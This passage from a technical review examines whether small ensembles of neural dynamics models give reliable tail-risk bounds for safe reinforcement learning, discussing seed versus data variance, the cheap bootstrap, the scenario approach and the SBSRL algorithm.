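$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m),$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the predictions $p_m$, and $H$ is the entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. If two networks put the probability of a collision at 10% and 90%, their average is 50% and $I$ is 0.37. If both put it at 50%, $I$ is zero, because the networks agree that the outcome is uncertain.

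Jain and Bates made $B$ versions of each training set by giving every example a random weight. They used weights instead of drawing examples with replacement so that each network could still learn from all the examples. They then trained $B$ networks with different seeds on every version. Disagreement between networks trained on the same version comes from the seeds. To isolate the effect of the data, Jain and Bates averaged the predictions over the seeds and compared the averages between versions.

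| Task | Training examples | Data component relative to seed component |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 0.21 |
| News articles | 120,000 | 0.42 |
| Photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | 1.28 million | 0.50 |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 0.55 |

Training randomness outweighed data sampling on all four tasks. The true ratios of data sampling to training randomness may be even lower, because an average over $B$ seeds still contains some seed noise. This noise inflates the differences between versions, just as too few particles inflate the differences between ensemble members. Without a correction, the excess is about $1/B$ of the seed component, or 0.25 for ImageNet ($B = 4$) and 0.1 for the other tasks ($B = 10$).

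An ordinary seed ensemble trained on the full data reproduced 83% to 94% of the seed component. Given the ratios in the table, its disagreement is 54% to 78% of the total from both sources. Mutual information is roughly proportional to variance when the differences are small, so the standard deviation from seeds alone would be 12% to 27% too low.

The total in this calculation is the bootstrap's estimate of epistemic uncertainty, and nobody knows the exact posterior for networks of this size. Jain and Bates could compute the posterior numerically for a logistic regression with two parameters, and 100 bootstrap fits looked much like 100 posterior draws. They also prove that the bootstrap estimate is correct in the limit of large datasets. The proof requires that the model can represent the true distribution and that the data identify the model's parameters, and they acknowledge that both conditions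 can be unrealistic for deep networks.

Seeds can also have the largest effect on one measure of performance while the data strongly affect another. In *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators*, Yen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained about 46,000 neural operators, networks that replace slow physical simulations by mapping one function to another. In one experiment they combined 50 training sets with 15 initialisations. The initialisation often accounted for the largest share of the variance in a network's overall error, averaged over all test functions. On a second problem, initialisation's share exceeded 80% for one of the four network designs whenever the training points formed a regular grid.

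They then checked whether an ensemble trained on one dataset could predict the 80% quantile of the error across all datasets and initialisations. For the overall error it usually could, at least when the training data were detailed enough. For individual test functions, the estimate was often wrong:

| Network design | Estimate off by more than 10% | Estimate off by more than 30% |
|---|---|---|
| DeepONet | 65% of functions | 16% of functions |
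| DeepONet with a polynomial component | 65% | 15% |
| Kernel neural operator | 45% | 2% |
| Fourier neural operator | 11% | 0.3% |

These figures come from the first problem. The second gave better results, with fewer than one function in ten off by more than 10% in most of the low-resolution settings. Networks trained on two different sets can perform equally well on average but fail on different inputs, and an ensemble trained on only one of the sets cannot show this. Because Yen and colleagues knew the exact solutions, they could calculate every network's true error, which an engineer with a real robot cannot do.

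A policy's expected cost falls between these two cases. It averages over many states, but only those the policy visits, and a few poorly covered states near an obstacle may determine most of it.

### Why averaging makes the data matter more

Sluijterman and colleagues seem to contradict Jain and Bates, since they argue that seed ensembles miss a large part of the uncertainty. Their starting point is a simple model of the error. For member $m$ of a seed ensemble,

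$$f_m=f+\varepsilon_{\text{data}}+\varepsilon_{\text{seed},m},$$

where $f$ is the true value. The term $\varepsilon_{\text{data}}$ has no index $m$ because all the members trained on the same dataset and inherited the same error from it. If the two kinds of error are independent, with variances $\sigma_{\text{data}}^2$ and $\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2$, the average of the $M$ members has variance

$$\sigma_{\text{data}}^2+\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{M}.$$

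Adding members to the ensemble averages out the seed errors but does not change the data error. The disagreement between members estimates only $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$.

They measured both variances on four simulated regression problems. The data contributed 37% to 48% of the variance of a single network, so the seeds contributed more on every problem, as Jain and Bates also found. In an average of five networks, however, the seed variance shrinks to a fifth, and the data's share rises to 75% to 82%. The two findings are therefore compatible. The data contribute more than the seeds to the variance of the average once $M$ exceeds $\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2/\sigma_{\text{data}}^2$. The lowest ratio of data to seed contributions that Jain and Bates report is 0.21, at which five members are enough if we read mutual information as variance.

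Jain and Bates suggest that training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data would. That can be good advice for a single network or a very small ensemble. With ten or more members, averaging has usually removed most of the seed error, and adding networks does not reduce error from other sources.

The spread of a seed ensemble can still be about right by accident. Algorithms usually compare the limit with the full spread $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$, without dividing the variance by $M$, so the seed variance takes the place of the missing data variance. With five members, the seed variance equals the error variance of the ensemble's average when $\sigma_{\text{data}}^2$ is 80% of $\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2$. In a concrete-strength problem, the seed variance was 6.45 and the data variance was 6.02. The average of five networks then has an error variance of $6.02+6.45/5=7.31$,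 so $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is only 6% smaller than the standard deviation of the error.

The two variances may not match in other settings, because they depend on different things. In another experiment, on protein structure, Sluijterman and colleagues trained 50 networks on identical targets and 50 on targets with fresh noise. With fewer than 5,000 data points, the data accounted for most of the variance. A safety engineer may have a large dataset but only a few records from the states in which accidents happen.

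To restore the missing term, they save each network after 70% of its training. After training finishes, they generate new targets from the network's own predicted means and variances, return to the saved state and repeat the last 30% of training on those targets. Because the network restarts close to its old solution, the change in its prediction mostly reflects the new data rather than a new seed. They average the squared change over the members to estimate $\sigma_{\text{data}}^2$. The procedure adds 30% to the training time. On three of the four problems, the two estimated variances added up to within 5% of the total they measured directly. On the fourth, the sum was 22% too high.

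They tested the resulting intervals on eight benchmark problems with known true functions, using five members and 100 simulated datasets per problem. At every test point, an 80% interval should contain the true value in 80 of the 100 datasets. On the concrete problem, the root-mean-square deviation from 80% across test points was 29 percentage points for the seed ensemble and 16 with the correction. The correction brought coverage closer to 80% on seven of the eight problems. At some test points, all the networks were wrong in the same direction regardless of the dataset, and neither method detects this bias.

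The ordinary bootstrap did much worse, with a typical deviation of 57 points on the concrete problem. On a problem about a robot arm, its 80% intervals almost never contained the true value, although they were only about 14% narrower than those of the seed ensemble. That difference in width is too small to explain the difference in coverage. The bootstrap networks' errors were also often about 20% larger, but that does not seem enough to explain it either. It is too early to conclude from this experiment that the bootstrap fails in general.

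### Bounds from a few resamples

Statisticians who use the bootstrap for percentile limits typically draw hundreds or thousands of resamples. To get a 95% upper limit, they recompute the estimate for each resample and take the value that 95% of the results fall below. With 1,000 resamples, 50 results lie above that value, which is enough to estimate it fairly well. With five, the limit is the largest result. Repeating the calculation 1,000 times is easy for an average or a regression, but not when each repetition requires training a dynamics model and simulating a policy in it.

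The cheap bootstrap, developed by the statistician Henry Lam, needs far fewer. Let $\hat J$ be the policy's expected cost in a model trained on the full dataset, and $\hat J_b^*$ its expected cost in a model trained on the $b$-th of $B$ resamples. The bootstrap principle is that $\hat J_b^*$ varies around $\hat J$ in the same way as $\hat J$ varies around the true cost $J$. If both errors are normal, with the same variance and independent of each other, then

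$$\frac{J-\hat J}{S}\sim t_B,\qquad S^2=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big(\hat J_b^*-\hat J\big)^2,$$

so $\hat J+t_{0.95,B}\,S$ is a 95% upper bound on the true cost. Because of the Student-t multiplier, a small $B$ makes the bound looser without lowering its coverage.

| Resamples $B$ | Multiplier of $S$ | Average margin compared with a known spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.31 | 3.1 times as large |
| 2 | 2.92 | 57% larger |
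| 5 | 2.02 | 17% larger |
| 10 | 1.81 | 7% larger |

If the full-data model gives a cost of 20 and five resamples give 16, 19, 20, 21 and 24, then $S$ is 2.6 and the bound is 25.3. With a limit of 25, the policy narrowly fails. Five models can therefore support a 95% bound on the expected cost under the true dynamics, but only if the assumptions hold. This bound does not provide the 95% quantile or the CVaR of single episodes.

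Neural networks fit those assumptions poorly in several ways. One is that training is random, so $\hat J_b^*$ differs from $\hat J$ partly because of the seeds. The difference contains seed noise from both runs, whereas the error of $\hat J$ contains noise from only one. With the variances from the concrete problem, this makes the estimated standard deviation about 23% too large, which is at least conservative. Partial retraining, as proposed by Sluijterman and colleagues, is one way to remove the excess. Jain and Bates also mention theoretical work by Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023) on eliminating training randomness, which relies on an approximation for very wide networks.

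Bias does more harm, because it shifts the whole bound. The method requires the bias of $\hat J$ to be small compared with its standard deviation, but Sluijterman and colleagues found points where the bias was large. They warn against trusting such intervals in regions with little training data, where the intervals' assumptions are certain to fail. The normality assumption is also doubtful, because a crash that happens only under some dynamics can give the distribution of expected costs two peaks. If the engineer resamples single transitions when only whole flights are independent, $S$ will be too small.

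### When all the members share an error

The part of the error that all members have in common can make a tail estimate badly wrong. In the running example (mean 20, standard deviation 3), the 95% bound is 24.9. Now let the members also share an error with a standard deviation of 6, twice that of their disagreement. With so many members that their own errors average out, the true cost differs from their mean by the shared error alone. It exceeds the bound with probability

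$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645}{2}\right)=20.5\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The stated 5% has become about 20%.

Enlarging the ensemble does not help. With the t correction from the previous section, the bound fails 16% of the time with five members and 18% with ten, and the rate approaches 20.5% as the ensemble grows. The t multiplier shrinks as members are added, which removes some of the extra margin that had partly covered the shared error. Reducing the failure rate to 5% would require a bound 3.29 standard deviations of the disagreement above the mean. The engineer can choose that multiplier only by knowing the ratio of two to one, which cannot be determined from the members' predictions.

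The worst-member rule improves with more members, but far less than it would if they were independent draws from the right distribution. With five members, the true cost exceeds the worst member's prediction 29% of the time, compared with 17% for independent draws. With the 59 members that Wilks's formula requires, the rate is 13% instead of 1.7%.

With a shared variance of 36 and an individual variance of 9, any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.8. The average of five such members is as accurate as the average of 1.19 independent members, and the average of 500 is as accurate as the average of 1.25 independent members.

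Koul and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they increased the ensemble from 10 members to 100, their averaged error rate rose from 0.209 to 0.219 for the runner, stayed at 0.141 for the hopper and fell from 0.072 to 0.068 for the walker. They suggest that the members may have been too similar or not accurate enough.

The differences between bootstrap members show roughly how large the error from having one particular dataset typically is, although the bootstrap does not remove that error. Varying only the seed does not provide this estimate. Neither procedure reveals an error that would be the same for every dataset collected in the same way. If the drone carried a one-kilogram parcel on every recorded flight and the model has no input for the parcel's weight, every resample and every seed leads to a model of a drone with a one-kilogram parcel. The members may agree almost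 perfectly, but their agreement gives no information about how accurate they are for a flight with a three-kilogram parcel.

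## Optimising a policy against the same few models

Even if ensemble members shared no errors, a pass would be weaker evidence of safety if the engineer chose the policy because it passed. The binomial calculations above assumed that the engineer fixed the policy before training the ensemble. Safe RL algorithms instead search for a policy that meets the constraint under the existing members. This search finds safe policies but also risky ones that happen to meet the constraint under those members.

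Suppose an engineer has ten candidate policies, each with a true risk of 20%, and tests each on its own five ensemble members. Each candidate passes with probability $0.8^5$, or 33%, so at least one of the ten passes with probability $1-(1-0.8^5)^{10}$, or 98%. The engineer will almost always find a policy to deploy, and its risk will be four times a tolerance of 5%.

Algorithms usually test all candidates on the same members, which can lower or raise the chance that at least one passes. If all ten candidates fail under the same fifth of the plausible dynamics, they pass or fail together, and the chance of a pass drops back to 33%. If just five candidates each fail under a different fifth, the ensemble rejects them all only when its five members fall in five different fifths, which happens 3.8% of the time. At least one candidate therefore passes in 96% of ensembles, compared with 86% if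 each candidate had its own members. Optimisation tends towards candidates with different failures, because it rewards policies that fail where the ensemble has no member.

### How gradient updates fit a policy to its models

Most algorithms don't work through a list of candidates. They adjust the policy's network weights $\theta$ in thousands of small steps and use the models to calculate each step. The update used by Peng and colleagues is

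$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\alpha}{1+\lambda}\left(\nabla_\theta J+\lambda\nabla_\theta\hat p\right),$$

where $J$ is the expected reward, $\hat p$ is the estimated probability of a safe episode, $\alpha$ sets the step size and $\lambda$ is a weight that grows while $\hat p$ is below its target. A plain count of safe trajectories has no useful gradient, because it jumps from one whole number to the next, so Peng and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation. Each update then shifts the weights in a direction that makes the simulated trajectories safer.

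Peng and colleagues assume a known distribution for the random term in their model, so their algorithm can draw new values for every update. With an ensemble, the algorithm reuses the same five models, and over 10,000 updates it keeps moving the policy towards whatever suits those five. Once the estimate satisfies the limit, $\lambda$ falls and the reward gradient pushes the policy towards riskier behaviour until the estimate is back at the limit. The final policy therefore tends to sit right at the limit according to the models, where a small error in the estimate determines whether it is safe.

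In the running example, a policy's expected cost has mean 20 and standard deviation 3 across the plausible dynamics, the limit is 25 and the risk is 4.8%. Suppose the optimiser can adjust only the speed, and that flying faster earns more reward and raises the expected cost by the same amount under all dynamics. The optimiser increases the speed until the worst of five members reaches exactly 25. The true dynamics violate the limit whenever they are worse than that member, so the risk is now 17% on average, and it is above 5% in 77% of ensembles. The worst-member rule has not changed, but the original policy had a margin below the limit that the optimiser removed by increasing the speed.

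*A Scenario-based Approach to Robust Control Design* (Crespo, Slagel and Kenny, 2024) proposes strategies for tuning a controller on an ensemble of scenarios and for preventing it from overfitting to them. The scenarios may represent different systems or operating conditions. A design with more adjustable settings can fit its scenarios more closely, and for one class of problems an exact formula gives the risk this adds.

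### The scenario approach

The formula comes from the scenario approach, which Calafiore and Campi (2005) developed in *Uncertain convex programs* for designs that must satisfy a constraint under an uncertain parameter. The method draws $M$ values of the parameter at random, called scenarios, and finds the best design that satisfies the constraint under all of them. This is the worst-member rule with the optimisation included. The theory concerns the resulting design's risk $V$, the probability that it violates the constraint under a new scenario from the same distribution.

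The problem has to be convex. In particular, any mixture of two designs that are acceptable under a scenario must also be acceptable under it. A scenario is a support constraint if removing it changes the solution, and a convex problem with $n$ decision variables has at most $n$ of these. For example, the narrowest straight strip that contains a cloud of points has three variables (slope, height and width), and three points on its edges determine it. Removing any other point leaves the strip unchanged.

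The other $M-n$ scenarios did not influence the solution, so they act as a fresh test that it passed. A design with a risk above $\varepsilon$ passes that many fresh draws with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{M-n}$. Nobody knows in advance which $n$ scenarios will matter, so Calafiore and Campi's bound multiplies this by the number of possible choices:

$$\Pr(V>\varepsilon)\le\binom Mn(1-\varepsilon)^{M-n}.$$

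Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, replaced it with a sharper bound,

$$\Pr(V>\varepsilon)\le\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\binom Mi\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{M-i},$$

which is exact when the problem always has $n$ support constraints. For a strip around 1,650 points, it gives a confidence of about 99.999% that the strip contains at least 99% of the distribution. The earlier bound limits the probability of failure only to 48.4, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

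The right-hand side is also the probability of seeing at most $n-1$ violations in $M$ draws when the risk is $\varepsilon$. A design that satisfies the constraint in all $M$ scenarios after $n$ variables are optimised therefore has the same guarantee as a design fixed beforehand that violates it in $n-1$ scenarios. The sample sizes of 59, 93 and 124 that allow zero, one and two violations for a fixed design are also the sizes needed when optimising one, two and three variables.

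| Decision variables | Average risk with 5 members | 95% upper bound on risk with 5 members | Members needed to bound the risk at 5% with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 45% | 59 |
| 2 | 33% | 66% | 93 |
| 3 | 50% | 81% | 124 |
| 5 | 83% | 99% | 181 |
| 10 | No guarantee | No guarantee | 311 |

The averages hold for problems that always have $n$ support constraints. In other convex problems the risk can be lower.

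A standard inequality for binomial tails turns the formula into a simpler sufficient condition:

$$M\ge\frac2\varepsilon\left(\ln\frac1\beta+n\right),$$

where $\beta$ is the tolerated probability that the guarantee fails. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, $\beta=0.001$ and $n=10$, it requires 677 scenarios. Solving the exact formula numerically brings this down to about 450. High confidence costs little, because $\beta$ enters only through its logarithm. At $\beta=0.00001$, Campi and Garatti's exact count is 581, while the earlier bound required 1,344. The number of variables is more expensive, since each one adds $2/\varepsilon=40$ scenarios to the simple condition.

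### Why a neural policy falls outside the theory

The simple condition does not apply to a neural policy, because the problem is not convex. One set of weights may steer a robot safely to the left of an obstacle and another safely to the right, while their average steers it straight into the obstacle. Even if the condition did apply, it would require about 400,000 models for a small policy, which might have 10,000 weights, each counted as a decision variable.

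*Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019), a paper on scheduling power plants, points out that the proofs use convexity only to limit the number of support constraints. The guarantee still holds if another argument limits that number and the support constraints alone reproduce the full solution. *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) calls useful bounds of this kind almost impossible to prove. It adds that in non-convex problems the support constraints alone often don't reproduce the full solution, and that finding the best solution is itself intractable.

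Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) extended the theory to non-convex problems and to decision rules that need not optimise anything. Their guarantee comes after the fact: the engineer solves the problem, then looks for a small subset of the scenarios that leads to the same decision. The same counting argument as before gives a bound of this type. If the subset has $k$ scenarios, then with confidence $1-\beta$ the risk is at most

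$$\varepsilon(k)=1-\left(\frac{\beta}{M\binom Mk}\right)^{1/(M-k)}\quad\text{for }k<M,$$

and there is no guarantee for $k=M$. At 95% confidence with five members, the bound is 79% for $k=1$ and 90% for $k=2$. With $k=10$, it takes about 1,300 members to bring the risk below 5%, compared with 311 in a convex problem with ten variables.

Finding the subset also takes a lot of computation. According to *Two-stage Robust Energy Storage Planning with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2021), the usual greedy search solves one non-convex problem for every scenario, to check whether removing it changes the decision. For an ensemble of five, this means training the policy five more times. The search cannot keep only the scenarios in which the design is exactly at the limit, because *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) notes that others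 may matter too. In deep RL, if every member supplies simulated data for the updates, removing any one of them changes the final weights at least slightly. Then $k=M$, and the bound on the risk is 100%.

### Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning

A guarantee that does not depend on the policy would avoid the problem. Vignola and colleagues prove such a guarantee for their algorithm, Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (SBSRL), when a Gaussian process models the dynamics.

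SBSRL starts by drawing $M$ functions from the Gaussian process, each a complete candidate for the dynamics. After every episode on the real system, it updates the process with the new data and clips each function to the resulting confidence band, replacing any prediction outside the band with the nearest value inside it. It then looks for the policy that earns the most reward under the mean prediction, subject to

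$$J_c(\pi,f^m)\le d-\Delta_\zeta\qquad\text{for }m=1,\dots,M,$$

where $f^m$ is the $m$-th clipped function and $\Delta_\zeta$ is a safety margin. Another constraint makes the policy visit states where the Gaussian process is still uncertain, so that the data remain informative. Training ends when no policy can meet both requirements.

The sample count comes from Prajapat and colleagues' theorem. In Vignola and colleagues' version, at least one sample lies within a distance $\zeta$ of the true dynamics everywhere, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

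$$M\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log\left(1-e^{-d_x(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta))}\right)}.$$

Here $d_x$ is the number of state variables, and $B$ limits how far and how irregularly the true dynamics may deviate from the prior mean. The term $e^{-\phi(\zeta)}$ is the probability that a random function from the process stays within $\zeta$ of the mean everywhere. The probability that it stays within $\zeta$ of the true dynamics is lower, but still at least $e^{-B^2/2}$ times this value. Both factors apply once for each state variable, so $d_x$ appears in the exponent.

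With $B=1$ and $\phi(\zeta)=2.5$, a random function stays near the mean with probability 8.2%, and near the truth with probability at least 5.0%. With $\delta=5\%$, one state variable requires 59 samples, two require 1,208, and four (the position, speed, angle and angular speed of a pole on a cart) require about 490,000.

The number of samples needed can be manageable when little is unknown. Prajapat and colleagues controlled a simulated pendulum with one unknown component in its dynamics and calculated that 70 samples were enough for 99.9% confidence. Even so, computing each action took about 105 milliseconds, seven times the length of a control step. For a car with three unknown components, they compared 200, 20,000 and 20 million samples. Larger samples gave tighter limits on where the car could go, eventually tight enough to show that a lane change would stay within the track. In both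 cases they estimated $\phi$ by simulation instead of using a theoretical bound.

The safety margin covers the remaining distance between the truth and the closest sample:

$$\Delta_\zeta=\frac{\zeta\sqrt{d_x}\,T^2C_{\max}}{\sigma_w},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost per step and $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the noise. At each step, the two models' predictions differ by at most $\zeta\sqrt{d_x}$. When this is small compared with the noise, the distributions of the next state largely overlap. Where they don't, the difference can affect at most the whole future cost, $TC_{\max}$. Adding this up over $T$ steps gives the factor $T^2$.

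That factor makes the margin large unless $\zeta$ is very small. With 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step, four state variables and noise of 0.1, a margin of 5 requires $\zeta=0.000025$, which is 1/4,000 of the noise. At $\zeta=0.001$, the margin would be 200, so no policy could meet a limit of 25. Shrinking $\zeta$ lowers the margin but raises $\phi(\zeta)$, and the number of samples grows exponentially with $\phi$.

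If the margin and sample count are large enough, every policy that satisfies the constraints has an expected cost of at most $d$ under the true dynamics. This holds in all episodes at once with probability at least $1-2\delta$, where the second $\delta$ allows for the true dynamics lying outside the confidence bands. A model that is close to the true dynamics for every state and action is close for whichever policy the optimiser picks, so further optimisation does not weaken the guarantee. In the scenario approach, the required sample grows with the number of decision variables. SBSRL's sample count has no term for the size of the policy, but it grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

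The two guarantees also differ. The scenario approach bounds the share of dynamics under which the design fails, and this bound applies to the real system only if that system's dynamics come from the same distribution as the samples. SBSRL's theorem doesn't need that assumption, but it requires a valid $B$, normally distributed noise and at least one policy already known to be safe.

### What the SBSRL experiments show about five members

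Vignola and colleagues tested the Gaussian-process version with 30 samples on a pendulum and a pole on a cart, with five runs on each. SBSRL met the cost limit in every episode, while a version that applied the constraint only to the mean prediction violated it on both tasks. In these runs, they redrew the dynamics at every step. In a separate comparison, they kept the sampled functions fixed, as the theory requires, and again saw no violations. A third variant, which drew new functions after every episode, violated the limit slightly on the cart task. Its reported mean and standard deviation are consistent with a violation in exactly one of the five runs.

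The version for larger problems replaces the Gaussian process with five neural networks. It keeps each network's simulated trajectories separate and gives the cost critic the identity of the network that produced each one, so the predicted long-term cost can differ between networks. LAMBDA's shared critic did not receive this information. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not cover the neural-network version, because nothing guarantees that one of the five networks is close to the true dynamics.

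An experiment with SBSRL used a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a stack of tyres. The controller acted 60 times a second, and its input was 45 numbers that combined recent measurements and commands. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, with a limit of 15. Training began with 25,000 transitions recorded under a safe but suboptimal policy and continued for 75 episodes on the real car, with three runs. SBSRL earned more reward than the initial policy and stayed within the limit, while a version that used the mean of the critic's predictions had higher costs during training.

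The two versions earned similar rewards on five simulated tasks, including ones with a humanoid and a four-legged robot, but only SBSRL met the limit consistently across all 25 runs. SBSRL also earned more than SOOPER, another safe RL algorithm. On the cart task, an ensemble of five members was enough to stay safe throughout training. Larger ensembles stayed further below the limit but earned slightly less reward.

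These results support pessimism about cost, but they are weaker evidence that a five-member ensemble measures risk well. A policy optimised until its mean predicted cost reaches the limit will often exceed that limit under the true dynamics, so almost any added caution should help. A fixed margin on the mean prediction might have worked too. The sweep has the same ambiguity as Gronauer and colleagues' experiment, because adding members also makes a worst-member rule stricter.

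The constraint is also on expected cost, which Vignola and colleagues estimate by averaging over several evaluation episodes. They state that the constraint does not limit the cost of every episode. The experiments therefore don't test a chance constraint or CVaR for single episodes.

Even for expected cost, 25 independent runs without a violation would only show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 11%. The runs were not fully independent, because Vignola and colleagues trained five initial models on one offline dataset and started five online runs from each. If the initial model largely determines whether a run fails, there are effectively only five independent tests, and the bound rises to 45%. For the three runs on the real car, the bound is 63%. The true dynamics of each simulated task also stayed the same across runs, so the results do not show how often the method would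 fail on a robot with different dynamics.

### Testing the finished policy on fresh members

An engineer can undo much of the selection effect by testing the finished policy on members the optimiser never used. Because the policy is fixed before the test, the binomial bounds apply again, however many weights it has. If the policy has no violations on 59 fresh members, the bound on the risk is 5%, but with only five fresh members it is 45%. Splitting an ensemble of ten into five for training and five for testing therefore removes the bias but leaves very little evidence. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs With Validation Tests* combines fresh tests with the number of support constraints, which gives better risk estimates than earlier after-the-fact bounds, but only for convex problems.

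The test members stop being fresh if the engineer keeps revising the policy until it passes. A modest increase in their number can compensate for this, as long as the engineer learns only whether each version passed. Allowing for up to $k$ attempts means dividing the 5% chance of error by $k$, so the number of test members becomes

$$M\ge\frac{\log(0.05/k)}{\log0.95}.$$

Ten attempts require 104 members instead of 59, and 1,000 attempts require 194. If the engineer also adjusts the policy to suit the members that failed, the formula no longer holds, because the test members are now being used for training.

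Drawing new models during training is relatively easy with a Gaussian process, but with neural networks every new model needs a training run. Vignola and colleagues explain that their guarantee can allow for new samples in every episode if the tolerated probability of failure is divided among the episodes. With their suggested division, the 75th episode needs about four times as many samples as would be needed if samples were drawn only once with the full tolerance, if nothing else changes.

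Fresh members cannot correct an error that all members share. Suppose ten candidate policies have the same true expected cost. For each candidate, the members share an error with a standard deviation of 6 and have individual errors with a standard deviation of 3, and all errors are independent between candidates. The engineer averages five members' predictions and picks the candidate with the lowest predicted cost. On average, that prediction is 9.5 below the true cost. Re-estimating the cost with fresh members trained on the same data, however many are used, reduces the average gap only from about 9.5 to 9.0. The remaining gap comes from the shared error, which the fresh members also have.

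## Larger ensembles and cheaper substitutes

An engineer who cannot train 59 new ensemble members can train a few more networks and hope that the tail estimate has settled, or look for a method that produces many draws from a single training run. Researchers have studied both approaches, mostly by measuring accuracy, reward or average uncertainty.

### Why averages settle before tails

In the running example (mean 20, standard deviation 3), the members' average has a standard error of $3/\sqrt M$, so nine members bring it down to 1. For a quantile at level $\alpha$, the large-sample formula is

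$$\text{standard error}\approx\frac{1}{f(q)}\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{M}},$$

where $f(q)$ is the density of the distribution at the quantile. The density is low in the tail, so few draws land near the quantile to show where it lies. A standard error of 1 takes about 40 members for the 95% quantile and 125 for the 99% quantile.

Intervals have a similar limit. If all draws come from the same distribution, the range from the lowest to the highest of $M$ draws contains one further draw with probability $(M-1)/(M+1)$. This probability is 67% for five draws and 82% for ten, and it takes 39 draws to reach 95%.

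Most studies of ensemble size average a score over thousands of test inputs, which hides how noisy each estimate is. A variance estimated from five normal draws has a standard error of 71%, but averaging over 10,000 inputs with independent errors reduces this to 0.7%, so the score looks stable. A safety engineer has one policy with one set of five expected costs, so the error in the variance estimate doesn't average out.

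Khalin, Zaychenkova and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling*, found that four ensemble members were generally about as good as ten for estimating epistemic uncertainty on medical questions. For aleatoric uncertainty, they fine-tuned a separate ensemble on the answers of several experts, which kept improving up to ten members. They scored each method by discarding the answers it rated most uncertain and measuring the accuracy of the rest. This result depends only on the order of the uncertainty scores, so multiplying every score by ten would not change it. Four members can therefore be enough to rank answers by uncertainty even if a 95% bound based on them would usually fail.

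Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, varied the ensemble size from 2 to 50 on a small classification problem and found that average uncertainty stayed fairly stable. They also trained ten networks on image datasets and compared the full ensemble with every possible group of five. They call these results quite robust too, but the epistemic component was consistently lower with five networks. When the networks were trained on all of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the epistemic component was 17% lower with five networks (0.0585) than with ten (0.0706).

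If the measure were a variance, dividing by $M$ instead of $M-1$ would explain a difference of 11%. Wimmer and colleagues used mutual information, which is more sensitive to a single member that disagrees with the rest. Suppose nine members are certain of one class and the tenth is certain of another. The mutual information is 0.47 bits. Half of the possible groups of five exclude the tenth member and have zero mutual information, while the other half have 0.72 bits, so the average is 0.36 bits, or 23% lower. The observed 17% lies between 11% and 23%, as we would expect if part of the disagreement came from single members. Wimmer and colleagues also warn that small ensembles systematically undersample low-density regions, and a crash that happens under only a few plausible dynamics belongs to such a region.

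Evidence on larger samples comes from sea temperatures. Jadhav, French and colleagues (2026), in *PODiff*, trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a prediction step by step, to produce detailed temperature maps of the sea off Western Australia from coarse ones. Each run of the model gives another plausible map. They checked how often the true temperature fell inside the intervals computed from these maps:

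| Stated coverage | 50 samples | 100 samples | 200 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.9% | 47.2% | 47.3% |
| 70% | 68.3% | 68.5% | 68.4% |
| 90% | 89.9% | 90.1% | 90.2% |
| 95% | 95.5% | 95.7% | 95.8% |

Increasing the number of samples from 50 to 100 raised coverage by 0.2 or 0.3 points, which at the 95% level moved it slightly further from the target. This is weak evidence that tails need more than 50 samples. It also does not support using ensembles of five or ten, because even the smallest sample was larger than the 39 draws needed for a 95% range. All the samples came from one trained network, so they correspond to particles rather than ensemble members.

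### Ensemble size and reward in reinforcement learning

Most RL experiments on ensemble size are in offline RL, where an algorithm trains a policy entirely on recorded data. The policy should avoid actions that the data barely cover, so many algorithms subtract an uncertainty penalty from the predicted reward. The experiments on ensemble size measure how much reward the final policy collects.

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2022) automatically searched over the number of dynamics models, the type of penalty and the length of the simulated trajectories. The search found combinations very different from the usual hand-tuned ones, and they earned much more reward. The best number of models therefore depends on the rest of the algorithm. In *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023) replaced the ensemble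 with a single model. They argued that an ensemble helps mainly by making the learned value function smoother, which an algorithm can enforce directly. Their single-model method matched or beat ensembles on reward. However, a single model provides only one point for estimating the tail across plausible dynamics.

Other offline methods train an ensemble of critics to predict the future reward of an action, without a dynamics model. SAC-N, which An, Moon and colleagues introduced in 2021, takes the lowest of $N$ predictions and used as many as 500 critics on some tasks. This number is weak evidence of how many draws an accurate estimate requires, because $N$ also sets the degree of pessimism. On average, the lowest of ten normal draws lies 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 500 lies 3.04 below it. An algorithm could get the same average pessimism from ten critics as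 from 500 by subtracting 3.04 standard deviations from their mean.

Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, kept the two apart. Their algorithm, MSG, trains $N$ critics and values an action at

$$\bar Q+\beta\,s_Q,\qquad\beta\le0,$$

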